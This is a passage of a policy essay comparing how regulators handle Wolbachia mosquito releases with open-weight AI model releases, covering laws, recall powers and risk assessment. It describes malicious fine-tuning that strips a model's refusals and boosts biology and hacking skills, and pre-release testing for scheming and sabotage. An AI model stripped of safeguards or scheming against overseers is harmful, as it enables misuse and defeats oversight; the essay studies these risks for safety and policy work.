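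The comparison probably overstates the cost. Telephone companies had to send people to take down physical equipment, whereas a company can often switch AI models by changing some software and testing the result. The committee also wants the government to support American alternatives, so it has a reason to make the problem look large. Its report is more convincing when it says that much of the use of these models is hard to track. A company may be unable to replace a model because it doesn't know the model is in a product it bought.

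A regulator should ask separately whether anyone can remove what was released and whether anyone can reduce the harm it does. The answer to the second question should include who would do the work, how quickly they could start and how long they would have to continue. For mosquitoes, a health authority can usually do most of this work within its own territory. For published weights, the work falls to websites, software makers, telephone companies and governments in many countries, most of which had no say in the release.

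## Finding the law and the authority that decide

A regulator can refuse a release only if a law covers it. When Scott O'Neill's team proposed the first *Wolbachia* releases, no Australian law clearly covered them, because lawmakers had not anticipated mosquitoes given a bacterium from another insect. Officials in Australia, and later in Brazil, interpreted existing laws broadly enough to include the releases. For open-weight models, legislators have mostly written new laws, which give authorities much less power to stop a release beforehand.

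### Mosquitoes under veterinary law

When the team's proposal reached the Australian authorities in 2010, no law dealt with new combinations of a mosquito and a bacterium. Laws on introducing new species did not apply because Australia already had both organisms. Gene-technology law did not apply because the team had injected a whole bacterium into mosquito eggs without changing the genes of either.

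The Australian Pesticides and Veterinary Medicines Authority (APVMA) took legal advice on whether *Wolbachia* was a veterinary chemical product and decided that it was, though officials could have concluded that the programme needed nobody's permission. Such a product is, broadly, something people give to an animal to treat a disease or change how its body works, including how it reproduces, and *Wolbachia* changes how mosquitoes reproduce. The APVMA, which normally assesses products such as livestock vaccines and worming tablets, therefore became responsible for regulating the mosquitoes. It allowed the 2011 releases after the national science agency, CSIRO, analysed the risks.

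The "veterinary product" label was useful, absurd as it sounds, because Australian law requires approval before anyone supplies such a product. The programme therefore had to wait for a decision. A law that only punished harm afterwards would have been little use, because the infection maintains itself.

Borrowed laws also come with tests designed for other products. Besides safety and effectiveness, the APVMA has to consider whether a product would damage Australia's trade. The trade test makes sense for a chemical that might leave residues in exported beef, but has little to do with mosquitoes in Cairns. The legal category can also change. The agency now regards genetically modified mosquitoes as agricultural chemicals because they alter the development and reproduction of a pest, so a mosquito can be the animal being treated under one definition and the pest under another.

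### Brazil's long exception

Brazil has a law on genetically modified organisms and a biosafety commission, CTNBio, that applies it. Turco and Paiva explain in *Regulations and institutional attributions for the evaluation of modified mosquitoes* (2021) that the *Wolbachia* mosquitoes never went before the commission because the law covers only organisms whose DNA or RNA has been changed by genetic engineering. The company Oxitec had to submit its mosquitoes to CTNBio because they carry an engineered gene that kills their offspring. CTNBio approved their commercial release in April 2014.

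Anvisa, Brazil's health regulator, granted the *Wolbachia* mosquitoes a special temporary registration in 2014, which is a permit for pesticide research. The permit limits early experiments on land to 1,000 square metres and later ones to 5,000, but its final phase has no limit on area or duration. By 2020 the programme had used this research permit to release mosquitoes in 30 districts of Rio de Janeiro and 34 of neighbouring Niterói.

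Anvisa knew this was a stopgap and had begun drafting a proper rule. The rule would cover both *Wolbachia* mosquitoes and Oxitec's modified ones as "macro-organisms" for controlling disease carriers in cities. Oxitec, which had CTNBio's approval but still could not sell its product, disputed Anvisa's authority over it and sued in January 2018. In March a federal court suspended Anvisa's proceedings. This also stopped work on rules for *Wolbachia* mosquitoes, because the same draft covered both kinds. A judge ruled for Oxitec in 2019 and the case went to appeal. Anvisa took the subject off its agenda and did not put it back until 2025.

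The programme meanwhile needed a new legal basis. Anvisa (2025) explains that the temporary registration was available only for pesticides, and that it had since classified the mosquitoes as a sanitising product, the category that includes household disinfectants and insecticides. It admitted that the mosquitoes did not really fit this category either, because its rules assume a chemical formula. In May 2022 it therefore granted a five-year exceptional authorisation to Fiocruz, the public health institute that runs the programme in Brazil. In June 2025 it granted another for large-scale production, on condition that the mosquitoes went only to the health ministry's national programme.

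Before that decision, in April 2025, inspectors had visited the mosquito factories and applied the requirements for sanitising products. They wanted calibrated instruments, batch numbers, a shelf life for the egg capsules and a label explaining how to hatch them. Some of these demands were valuable, such as the insistence by Anvisa's staff that no batch leave the factory until tests had confirmed that the mosquitoes carried *Wolbachia*. Releasing uninfected ones would add to the insects that spread dengue. But rules for sanitising products do not deal with a product that breeds and moves into the next street. Anvisa had to cover that through conditions on the authorisation, such as regular data from the release areas and the results of the Belo Horizonte trial.

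Oxitec returned in March 2025, this time asking to sell its own *Wolbachia* mosquitoes. Its lawsuit had frozen the rules, and it now complained that the lack of rules was holding it up, although that lack had not prevented Anvisa from authorising Fiocruz. Oxitec did wait longer, at about sixteen months. Anvisa authorised Fiocruz's expansion about eight months after the health ministry first asked, and within four weeks of the updated request.

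In an opinion on the request, Anvisa (2026) proposed another five-year exception, with tighter conditions. Oxitec could supply mosquitoes only to the national programme, and only for places where the health ministry had formally agreed to their use. Anvisa rejected general commercial sale. In July, Gomes (2026) reported in *Anvisa autoriza produção de Aedes aegypti com bactéria* that the agency had authorised production, apparently on these terms.

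The opinion separates approval of the product from approval of the release. Anvisa checks that a factory can make mosquitoes of the right quality, while the health ministry, with states and cities, decides where they go. This division is sensible but can leave gaps. Some strains are incompatible, so two approved releases in adjoining areas could in principle interfere with each other. Oxitec asked to use two strains, *w*Mel and *w*AlbB, and Anvisa's staff wanted the ministry's specialists to assess whether mosquitoes from different producers would interfere in this way. The final conditions do not list that assessment separately.

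Brazil still has no specific rule for these mosquitoes twelve years after its first releases. In mid-2026, Anvisa was preparing an analysis of the options while the health ministry was planning to extend the method to 72 priority municipalities. The agency's inspectors had warned that temporary authorisations have a weak legal basis. The exceptions have allowed a good public health measure to continue, but have left it dependent on a series of individual decisions.

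### When the purpose decides

In the United States, which agency regulates a mosquito release depends on its purpose. Under guidance the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in October 2017, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates as pesticides any mosquito products intended to reduce the number of mosquitoes. The FDA regulates those intended to reduce the virus inside mosquitoes or to prevent disease in people.

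The EPA regulates male-only releases. In November 2017 it registered MosquitoMate's *Wolbachia* males for use against the Asian tiger mosquito in 20 states and the District of Columbia. The FDA would regulate a replacement release, whose purpose is to reduce dengue. Even after federal approval, state and local authorities decide whether to allow a release. Anvisa cites this as a precedent for its own division of the work.

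Sorting by purpose works fairly well for mosquitoes, because a programme has one main aim and can state it. It would work badly for a general-purpose language model, because the developer's stated purpose reveals little about what people will do with the weights. One person may use the model to translate letters and another to look for flaws in software.

Indonesia relied more directly on its health authorities. In 2022, after the Yogyakarta trial, the health minister issued a decree setting up a pilot in five cities. The ministry did not have to describe a mosquito as a drug or a disinfectant, but it was authorising releases that it wanted itself. Brazil's arrangement has caused delays, but it gives a separate agency a chance to object.

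International law adds little. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on the movement of modified organisms between countries, covers living things with a new combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology. It defines modern biotechnology as laboratory techniques that work on nucleic acids, or the fusion of cells from different taxonomic families. A mosquito with *Wolbachia* arguably contains a new combination of genetic material, but injecting a whole bacterium into an egg is neither. The Protocol covers Oxitec's modified mosquitoes and would cover gene drives, but it most likely does not apply to *Wolbachia*, so a government whose neighbour releases *Wolbachia* near the border cannot use it to demand a say. *Wolbachia* spreads only a few hundred metres a year, so this is a small problem for most countries.

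### A better precedent in soybeans

Extending old laws to cover Wolbachia mosquitoes worked largely because the people releasing the mosquitoes wanted permission. A public programme that needs a city's cooperation and its residents' trust has little reason to release mosquitoes in secret. Few others had the means or motive to breed them.

Turco and Paiva recall that Brazilian farmers began planting genetically modified soybeans in the 1990s, using seeds brought in from Argentina without approval. Brazil's biosafety commission, CTNBio, approved a modified soybean from Monsanto in 1998. Opponents sued and won, but the soybeans kept spreading despite the law and the court ruling, because enforcement was weak and farmers expected the seeds to lower their costs.

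Model weights are more like the soybeans, because anyone who has them can multiply them and many people have good reasons to want them. A regulator therefore can't count on a single responsible organisation to stay in charge of the weights it has released.

### Europe's rules for open models

Özcan and colleagues regard the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, as one of the most comprehensive attempts to regulate both advanced models and open weights. Under Article 53, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market must write technical documentation and supply information to companies that build on it. The Act lifts these two duties if the model has a free and open-source licence and its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission interpreted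 "free and open-source" strictly in its July 2025 guidelines, so a model whose licence forbids commercial use is not exempt.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add others. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and protect the model against theft, whether or not the weights are public.

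A calculation shows how much depends on the threshold. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed to train a language model at six calculations for each active parameter and each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model published in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

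That is about a third of the European threshold, though the model was among the strongest open ones when it was released. The Commission can still designate such a model based on its capabilities, but officials would have to notice it in time. A numerical threshold is easy to apply, but it becomes less useful as developers learn to train more capable models with less computing power.

Even above the threshold, no developer has to wait for the Commission's permission, which is the largest difference from Australian veterinary law. In 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that, because misuse of open weights is hard to monitor, the code emphasises safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to later users. This advice is reasonable, but the developer still decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

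### What a recall order could reach

Article 93 appears to give the Commission a much stronger power, to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these powers apply from 2 August 2026.

The Act defines recall only for AI systems, which are finished products built on models. Recalling a system means having it returned to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A company that offers hosted access could do this quickly by switching the model off. Returning a file of published weights achieves nothing, because the person returning it can keep a copy. Disabling the weights would require a remote switch, which anyone able to alter the model or the software that runs it could remove.

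Taking a model out of service is more realistic, at least for some users. The developer could delete its download page, ask other websites to delete their copies and tell known business customers to stop using the model. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that reported on open weights in 2024, points out that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. Legal demands have a better chance there than against a small model on somebody's laptop, because a data centre has an owner, an address and a business to protect.

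How a developer publishes a model also affects whether it can be recalled. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released through BitTorrent, a system designed so that users pass pieces of a file directly to one another and no single party controls distribution. A recall order to Mistral would not have reached most of the copies.

The Act also leaves a gap for people who alter a model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. The person who makes the model more dangerous may therefore have no duties under this part of the Act, while the original developer has duties but no control over the altered copy. Other laws may apply if that person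 uses the altered model to commit a crime, but they do not provide a power to recall it.

After a model's weights are published, the Commission could still use Article 93 to persuade cloud companies and careful businesses in Europe to drop a dangerous model, which would reduce its effects. But the power is much stronger before publication. If a developer offers hosted access first, the Commission could evaluate the model and ask for restrictions while the developer still has the only copy.

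### American states and the off switch

California's legislature addressed the problem of copies in SB 1047, a bill it passed in 2024. Before training a very large model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down completely. An early draft applied this requirement to all copies and derivatives of the model. That would have nearly banned publishing weights, since no developer could shut down copies on other people's computers. Legislators later limited the requirement to copies the developer controls.

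The change made the duty possible to fulfil but removed most of its effect on open-weight models. A developer could have published a model, shut down its own copy when something went wrong and complied with the law while thousands of other copies kept running. A stronger safeguard in the bill would have forbidden developers to make a model available if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing partly that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

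SB 53, which California adopted a year later, relies on disclosure. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold and about thirty times the estimate for DeepSeek-V3. The law counts letting others copy or modify a model as deployment, so a developer that publishes weights must issue a transparency report just as it would for a hosted service. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, which has to cover how they secure unreleased weights, though such measures no longer help once the weights are published.

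New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027. It will require safety frameworks and prompt incident reports from developers above the same revenue level, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state settled on disclosure instead. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, and is the first state law to require them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

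Audits and published frameworks can make a reckless release embarrassing, and they give courts something to compare a developer's conduct with. They may work quite well on a large company with a reputation to lose. But a disclosure law has the same weakness as Europe's notification duty, because a developer can fill in every form correctly and still publish weights it shouldn't.

### Washington and Beijing

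The federal government has carefully considered restricting open weights and has mostly decided against it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI commissioned the NTIA report, which recommended in July 2024 that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act, without restricting the models then available. The agency recognized a problem with this approach. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify a restriction might come only after the release it should have prevented.

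President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. That July, his administration said in its AI Action Plan that the choice between open and closed release was "fundamentally up to the developer" and promised to support open models. At about the same time, Özcan and colleagues found that no enforceable federal framework specifically governed the development or release of open weights.

Congress has shown more concern about where the models come from. The House chairmen's report of November 2026, which Smalley summarises, recommends keeping Chinese open-weight models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A government can do this without recalling anything, because it is acting as a customer and protecting its own networks. The restriction would protect those networks from faults in the models, but would not stop a criminal from using them.

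China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues say the measures deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for unexpected dangerous abilities. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company that runs an open model as a chatbot must comply. They have much less bearing on a foreigner who downloads the weights and runs them abroad. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so other governments depend partly on a regulator that has no duty to protect their citizens.

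Model weights have no equivalent of the Cartagena Protocol. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI for the public good but did not address the particular risks of advanced models. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. This gap matters more than the one for *Wolbachia* because weights cross borders immediately.

### Whether an old law would do for weights

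The United States has tried before to regulate freely copied software under an old law. Until the 1990s it classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, an encryption program for ordinary people, and copies soon reached other countries. The federal government investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. In 1999 a panel of appeals judges held that encryption source code could be protected speech, and by 2000 the government had largely stopped restricting published code.

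Export law also briefly applied to AI weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted published weights, since export controls generally do not cover information already available to everyone. A company would therefore have needed permission to send a powerful model to one foreign customer, but could have published the same model worldwide without it. In May, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

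Finding a legal category for model weights is easy enough, and an odd one can still work, as it did when Australia regulated the mosquitoes as a veterinary product. Australia's requirement that an agency agree before the release is the part worth copying. An American law requiring such approval for weights would face a serious free-speech challenge, though a court might treat billions of numbers differently from code that people write and read. Whatever the category, the authority would need staff able to test a model, access to it before publication and the power to refuse its release.

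An approval process for open-weight models would also need to be quick. A sixteen-month wait does not make mosquitoes less useful, but an open model delayed that long may have no users left. A process as slow as Brazil's would amount to a ban and give developers good reason to move elsewhere. A fast process limited to the few most capable models would be much easier to defend.

The harder problem is that publication can move abroad. If Brazil refuses a mosquito release, Brazilians do not get the mosquitoes, whatever Colombia decides, but a European refusal would keep a model from Europeans only if nobody published an equally capable one elsewhere. However, training the most capable models takes so much money and computing that few countries have developers able to do it. Mistral is in France, and the other leading publishers of open weights are mostly in the United States and China. An agreement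 among the EU and those two governments would cover most of the important releases, but none of the three now requires its developers to get permission before publishing.

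## Assessing the risk before release

A regulator needs evidence to decide whether to refuse a release. When *Wolbachia* mosquitoes were new, nobody had data on what they would do in a town over several decades, so CSIRO, the Australian science agency, asked people who knew about mosquitoes, dengue or life in Cairns to estimate the chances of harm. AI developers can test a model before they publish it, which should make its risks easier to assess. But an assessor also needs a comparator, the situation against which to measure harm. For a new AI model, the comparator is the models already public, and these change much faster than the wild mosquitoes used as the comparator for *Wolbachia* releases.

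### From 109 hazards to one number

Murphy, Jansen and colleagues completed CSIRO's *Risk Analysis on the Australian release of Aedes aegypti* in March 2010. The work took eight months, according to a World Mosquito Program fact sheet (2014). Three of the four analysts later explained the method in *Risk Associated with the Release of Wolbachia-Infected Aedes aegypti Mosquitoes* (Murray, Jansen and De Barro, 2016).

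The risk assessment covered two unwanted outcomes. The programme might fail to release its mosquitoes on time, or the release might do more harm over the next 30 years than the mosquitoes already there would. Harm could mean more disease, damage to the local economy, weaker mosquito control or changes in the insects and viruses.

The analysts counted a missed release as a risk and scored it as a failure of planning. That is odd in a safety assessment, since a missed release is mainly the programme's problem. There is a case for including it, because people go on catching dengue if a useful release never happens, but the analysts did not estimate how many people would fall ill.

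In May 2009, researchers connected with the project listed 52 hazards in a two-hour session. Workshops and public seminars brought the total to 109, from trouble breeding enough mosquitoes to a fall in tourism. The analysts dropped hazards irrelevant to both outcomes, merged similar ones, and then arranged the rest in two Bayesian networks, one for each outcome.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked probabilities, in which arrows lead from causes to effects. Experts estimate how likely each effect is under every combination of its causes. In an invented example, there is a 50% chance that residents come to believe dengue has gone. The chance that they stop emptying the water containers where mosquitoes breed is 30% if they believe this and 10% if they don't. The overall chance that they stop is therefore 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2, or 20%. Software repeats this calculation through the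 diagram to find the probability of the unwanted outcome.

The experts included academics, officials and residents. They worked in groups of three or four before discussing their estimates together, and some also replied by email. At first, their estimates for a single event could range from 0.1 to 0.9. The analysts clarified definitions, added new research results and held further workshops until the group agreed.

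The networks gave a 45.9% chance that the programme would miss its release date and a 12.5% chance that the release would cause some added harm within 30 years. The analysts then needed to know how bad the harm would be. They defined risk as likelihood multiplied by consequence, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. For added harm, the experts agreed on 0.10 for each:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

The analysts had labelled any risk up to 0.01 "negligible". A one-in-eight chance of harm fell within that range because the experts expected the harm to be slight.

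The highest-scoring hazard was that residents would think the danger of dengue had passed and relax their own mosquito control. The experts gave this a likelihood of 0.5 and a consequence of 0.4, for a risk of 0.20, or "low". Ecological damage had little influence on the result. The experts also considered whether dengue virus might evolve into something worse, but thought this unlikely because *Wolbachia* gives the virus fewer chances to spread.

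### How much weight the numbers can bear

A consequence of 0.10 is a group's judgment of how serious the harm would be, not a measure of deaths or dollars, and another group might have chosen 0.3. Murray and colleagues accept that people judge risk differently and that some respondents struggled with the definitions, but they argue that opinion was the best available substitute for missing data and that later measurements can replace it. Relying on opinion is reasonable for a new technology, but it makes the second decimal place meaningless.

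The final ratings also used likelihoods that the experts agreed on, not ones taken directly from the networks. For failing to release on time, the experts agreed on 0.20, less than half the network's 0.459. Using the network's figure would have raised this risk from "very low" to "low". For added harm, using the network's figure makes almost no difference, because 0.125 × 0.10 is still about 0.01.

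A different problem comes from the risk matrix, the table analysts use to turn a likelihood and a consequence into a label. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, criticised these tables on mathematical grounds. Each cell covers a wide range of likelihoods and consequences, so very different risks can get the same label, and a smaller risk can even get a worse label than a larger one.

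CSIRO's own matrix ranks one hazard above another that has a higher product of likelihood and consequence. The experts thought a lack of funding was extremely unlikely but would be disastrous for the programme. Its likelihood was at most 0.01, so the product was also at most 0.01, yet the matrix labels it "very low". Problems with community compliance scored at least 0.11 on both scales, which gives a product of at least 0.012, but the matrix labels them "negligible". Giving extra weight to disasters would be sensible for a permanent release, but risk would then no longer be simply likelihood times consequence.

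In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested Cox's criticism on Canadian data about infections from blood transfusions. Risks that differed a thousandfold received the same "low" label. The researchers could produce a wrong ranking only by adding invented data points, so the problem was real but limited in practice. They advise using matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them.

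Murray and colleagues reply to Cox that their networks captured how hazards affect one another, that they kept updating the estimates, and that they chose experts who knew the field well. These are good practices, but each cell of the matrix still covers just as wide a range of risks. The final ratings also did not use the networks' results, which weakens the first reply.

The analysis's independence is also open to question. The University of Queensland, where the mosquito project was based, contracted CSIRO to do it, and Murray reports a grant from the university, though applicants often pay for safety studies. CSIRO finished before the programme had found a regulator, so no authority had told the analysts what to examine. They used Australia's framework for genetically modified organisms, asked an outside panel to oversee the methods and published the whole analysis, which at least lets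 others check the reasoning.

The analysis is more useful as a systematic search for possible harms than as a measurement of risk. It drew attention to household mosquito control, which a programme can support by telling residents to keep emptying containers. A regulator should give much less weight to the word "negligible" than to the reasons behind it.

### A second panel in Indonesia

Indonesia's research ministry commissioned its own assessment using the CSIRO method. *Reduced dengue incidence following deployments of Wolbachia-infected Aedes aegypti in Yogyakarta, Indonesia* dates it to 2016, after a limited first release in 2014 but before the large Yogyakarta trial. Buchori, Mawan and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Risk Assessment on the Release of Wolbachia-Infected Aedes aegypti in Yogyakarta, Indonesia*. A core team of four and 20 other experts, including virologists, an economist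 and a psychologist, also looked 30 years ahead and concluded that the risk was negligible.

| | CSIRO | Indonesian panel |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards identified | 109, for both outcomes | 56, for added harm only |
| Likelihood of added harm | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| Consequence | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Risk | 0.010 | 0.0088 |
| Highest-rated hazard | Residents think dengue has gone (0.20) | Social conflict and class action lawsuits (0.38 each) |

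The two results look like a successful replication only because the panels disagreed about nearly every input in ways that cancelled out. The Australians thought harm was fairly unlikely and would be minor, while the Indonesians thought it about nine times less likely and eight times as serious. When a release cannot be recalled, a small chance of serious harm deserves more caution than a larger chance of slight harm, even if likelihood multiplied by severity is the same.

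The Indonesian panel sensibly included how easily people could reverse the damage in its definitions for the consequence scale, so an irreversible harm scored higher than a temporary one of the same size.

The panel's estimate of the overall likelihood of harm is harder to accept. Buchori and colleagues report a 4.7% chance of ecological harm, 7.0% for public health, 10.5% for mosquito control and 18.3% for economic and social harm, but only 1.1% for "cause more harm" overall. If any one of these harms were enough to count as "more harm", the overall chance would be at least 18.3%. The experts must have assumed that a release could cause one of these harms without leaving people worse off on the whole. That assumption may be right, but it greatly lowers the overall estimate.

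Complacency, the top worry in Australia, scored only 0.10 × 0.75 in Indonesia. The panel was more concerned about conflict between residents, who had already disagreed about safety after the 2014 release, so local knowledge rightly affected the ranking. The published account had at least one author affiliated with the World Mosquito Program in Yogyakarta, so this assessment was not fully independent of the programme either.

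### What a published model adds

Both panels asked whether a release would make things worse than they already were. For AI, people call this added risk marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies already pose. If a model only repeats instructions that anyone can find with a search engine, publishing it adds little danger, even if its answers look alarming.

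The *International AI Safety Report (2025)*, written by a group of experts, describes a high-level consensus that assessors should judge open releases by comparing them with existing tools. However, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework (2026)*, most current evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

Assessors also have to choose which version of the model to test. Developers used to report how often a new open model refused dangerous requests, which only describes the model as published. Fine-tuning can remove those refusals, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues think developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). A useful assessment therefore has to cover what the model can do after somebody has altered it.

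Mosquito programmes have no close equivalent of this test, because CSIRO's experts had to consider evolution but not deliberate tampering.

### Testing gpt-oss at its worst

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it modified the model as an attacker might. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the method, malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed a skilled group with good data and several million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, after which it refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security.

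They compared the altered model with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's hosted model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model could, for example, meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web access.

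The extra training helped the model much less with computer security. The researchers tested models on puzzles from hacking competitions and on five simulated networks that a model had to break into step by step. The altered model may have improved slightly on the hardest puzzles, but it stayed below o3. No model broke into any of the networks without hints. Most failures came from poor planning and poor use of tools, which brief training in hacking does not fix.

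Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing what open models could do. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. The researchers did not give the rival models the same extra training, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could be. The comparison therefore errs on the side of caution by making gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous.

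The comparison with o3 is biased in the other direction. The biology tests used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent an attacker who gets around its safeguards. But OpenAI can monitor and switch off o3 and cannot do so with the open-weight model, so the two may not be equally dangerous even if they score the same.

The researchers also note that their training data was small, their tools were simple, and most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. A patient attacker might do better. The study is still much more informative than a table of refusal rates, and it gives a concrete estimate that others can criticise.

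Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises OpenAI for judging its own model under its own policy without external oversight. CSIRO was at least separate from the university that wanted to release the mosquitoes. Transformer also reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks, without comparable evaluations, so OpenAI was more exposed to criticism for its model than developers that had done less to evaluate theirs.

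### The assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines used a similar approach for Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. Its own tests covered weapons and hacking, general misuse, and harmful requests in text, images and sound across 17 languages. Four outside organisations got early access. Scale AI looked for breaches of Thinking Machines' rules, and Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users. FAR.AI tested weapons and hacking knowledge, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

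The company also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them through its weapons and hacking tests. These versions gave no more help than comparable open models already did, and the company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

Using outside testers is better than relying mostly on internal work. However, the company describes training Inkling to stop refusing, whereas OpenAI also tried to make gpt-oss better at dangerous tasks, so the Inkling test seems to represent a less ambitious attacker. The company's public statement gives conclusions without scores, so a regulator could not check how close the comparison was.

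Thinking Machines calls the finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", because a model can also make existing capabilities easier to use. It considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would do this, and decided that they would not. The hazard that Murray and colleagues ranked highest also depended more on how people would behave after the release than on the mosquitoes themselves.

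### When the comparator moves

Wild *Aedes aegypti* change slowly, for example by evolving resistance to insecticides. In a town that has had no releases, an official who compares altered mosquitoes with wild ones will get much the same result ten years later. But a comparison of a new AI model with existing ones can be out of date before the assessor has finished. SecureBio's tests of gpt-oss left out Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 because they came out after the analysis was complete.

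Each model that passes an assessment also becomes one of the models the next is compared with. Wallace and colleagues say that some of their tests have margins of error of several points. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, a gap that a tester cannot tell from chance. If the first model scores 40%, the tenth model after it scores 70%, yet every developer can truthfully report no measurable added risk.

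The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" problem and recommends setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before measuring marginal risk. OpenAI's researchers likewise say that assessors using their method should consider the absolute risk of an open release as well as the marginal risk, because a series of small steps could reach a dangerous level. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach "High".

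Their study also shows how quickly the background can change. In August 2025, they judged the best models at the time to be well below expert hackers. Eight months later, Anthropic announced what Claude Mythos Preview could do. Open models may catch up soon, since Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models are only 6 to 12 months behind the frontier.

One remedy is to measure risk against a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. Developers are inconsistent about which they use. A developer that reported risk against both would show how much its own model adds and how far the total has risen. Similarly, if a mosquito programme ever replaces *w*Mel with another strain, the regulator should compare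 the new mosquitoes with both the original wild ones and those carrying *w*Mel.

Regulators in other fields also compare new products with existing ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) mentions a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing ones. That standard gets stricter as trains become safer, whereas a comparison with the most dangerous AI model available gets easier to pass as models become more capable. Williams and colleagues also doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

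### Whether holding back one model achieves anything

One objection is that withholding a model is pointless once people can download an equivalent one. If ten models already give an attacker the same help, withholding an eleventh prevents very little crime and denies everyone else its benefits. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety policies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to this kind of comparison with existing models. Anthropic and OpenAI justify it by arguing that stricter safeguards on their own models would do little to reduce the total risk when equivalent models are already available.

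The argument is sound if the models are interchangeable, but Williams and colleagues doubt that they usually are. An attacker may not know that the more dangerous model exists, or may find it harder to run than a famous one. Two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either alone. For accidents, such as bad medical advice, the harm grows with the number of users, so another unsafe model can do damage even if it is no worse than the rest.

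*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also raises a moral objection. It questions whether "everyone else is doing it" can excuse putting everyone's lives at risk, and argues that developers should instead coordinate not to build systems with unacceptable risks. This is persuasive as advice to the whole industry, but less useful to a regulator who has one application to decide and no power over the other ten developers.

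The reply is therefore a good reason to allow many individual releases, but not to stop counting the total. A fixed limit matters most for the first model to cross it, because refusing that model can still keep a capability out of public hands. By the time a second or third developer applies, refusing is much less useful. So the regulator has to set the limit in advance and test models close to it, including those that seem only slightly better than the last.

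The total risk can also fall as defences improve, for example if laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA more carefully. A fixed comparator should allow for these improvements, provided somebody checks that they have happened.

### Who has to prove what

Australia's approval process put the burden of proof on the mosquito programme, so weak evidence would have delayed the release. AI developers mostly need no such approval and can release a model even when its risks are poorly understood.

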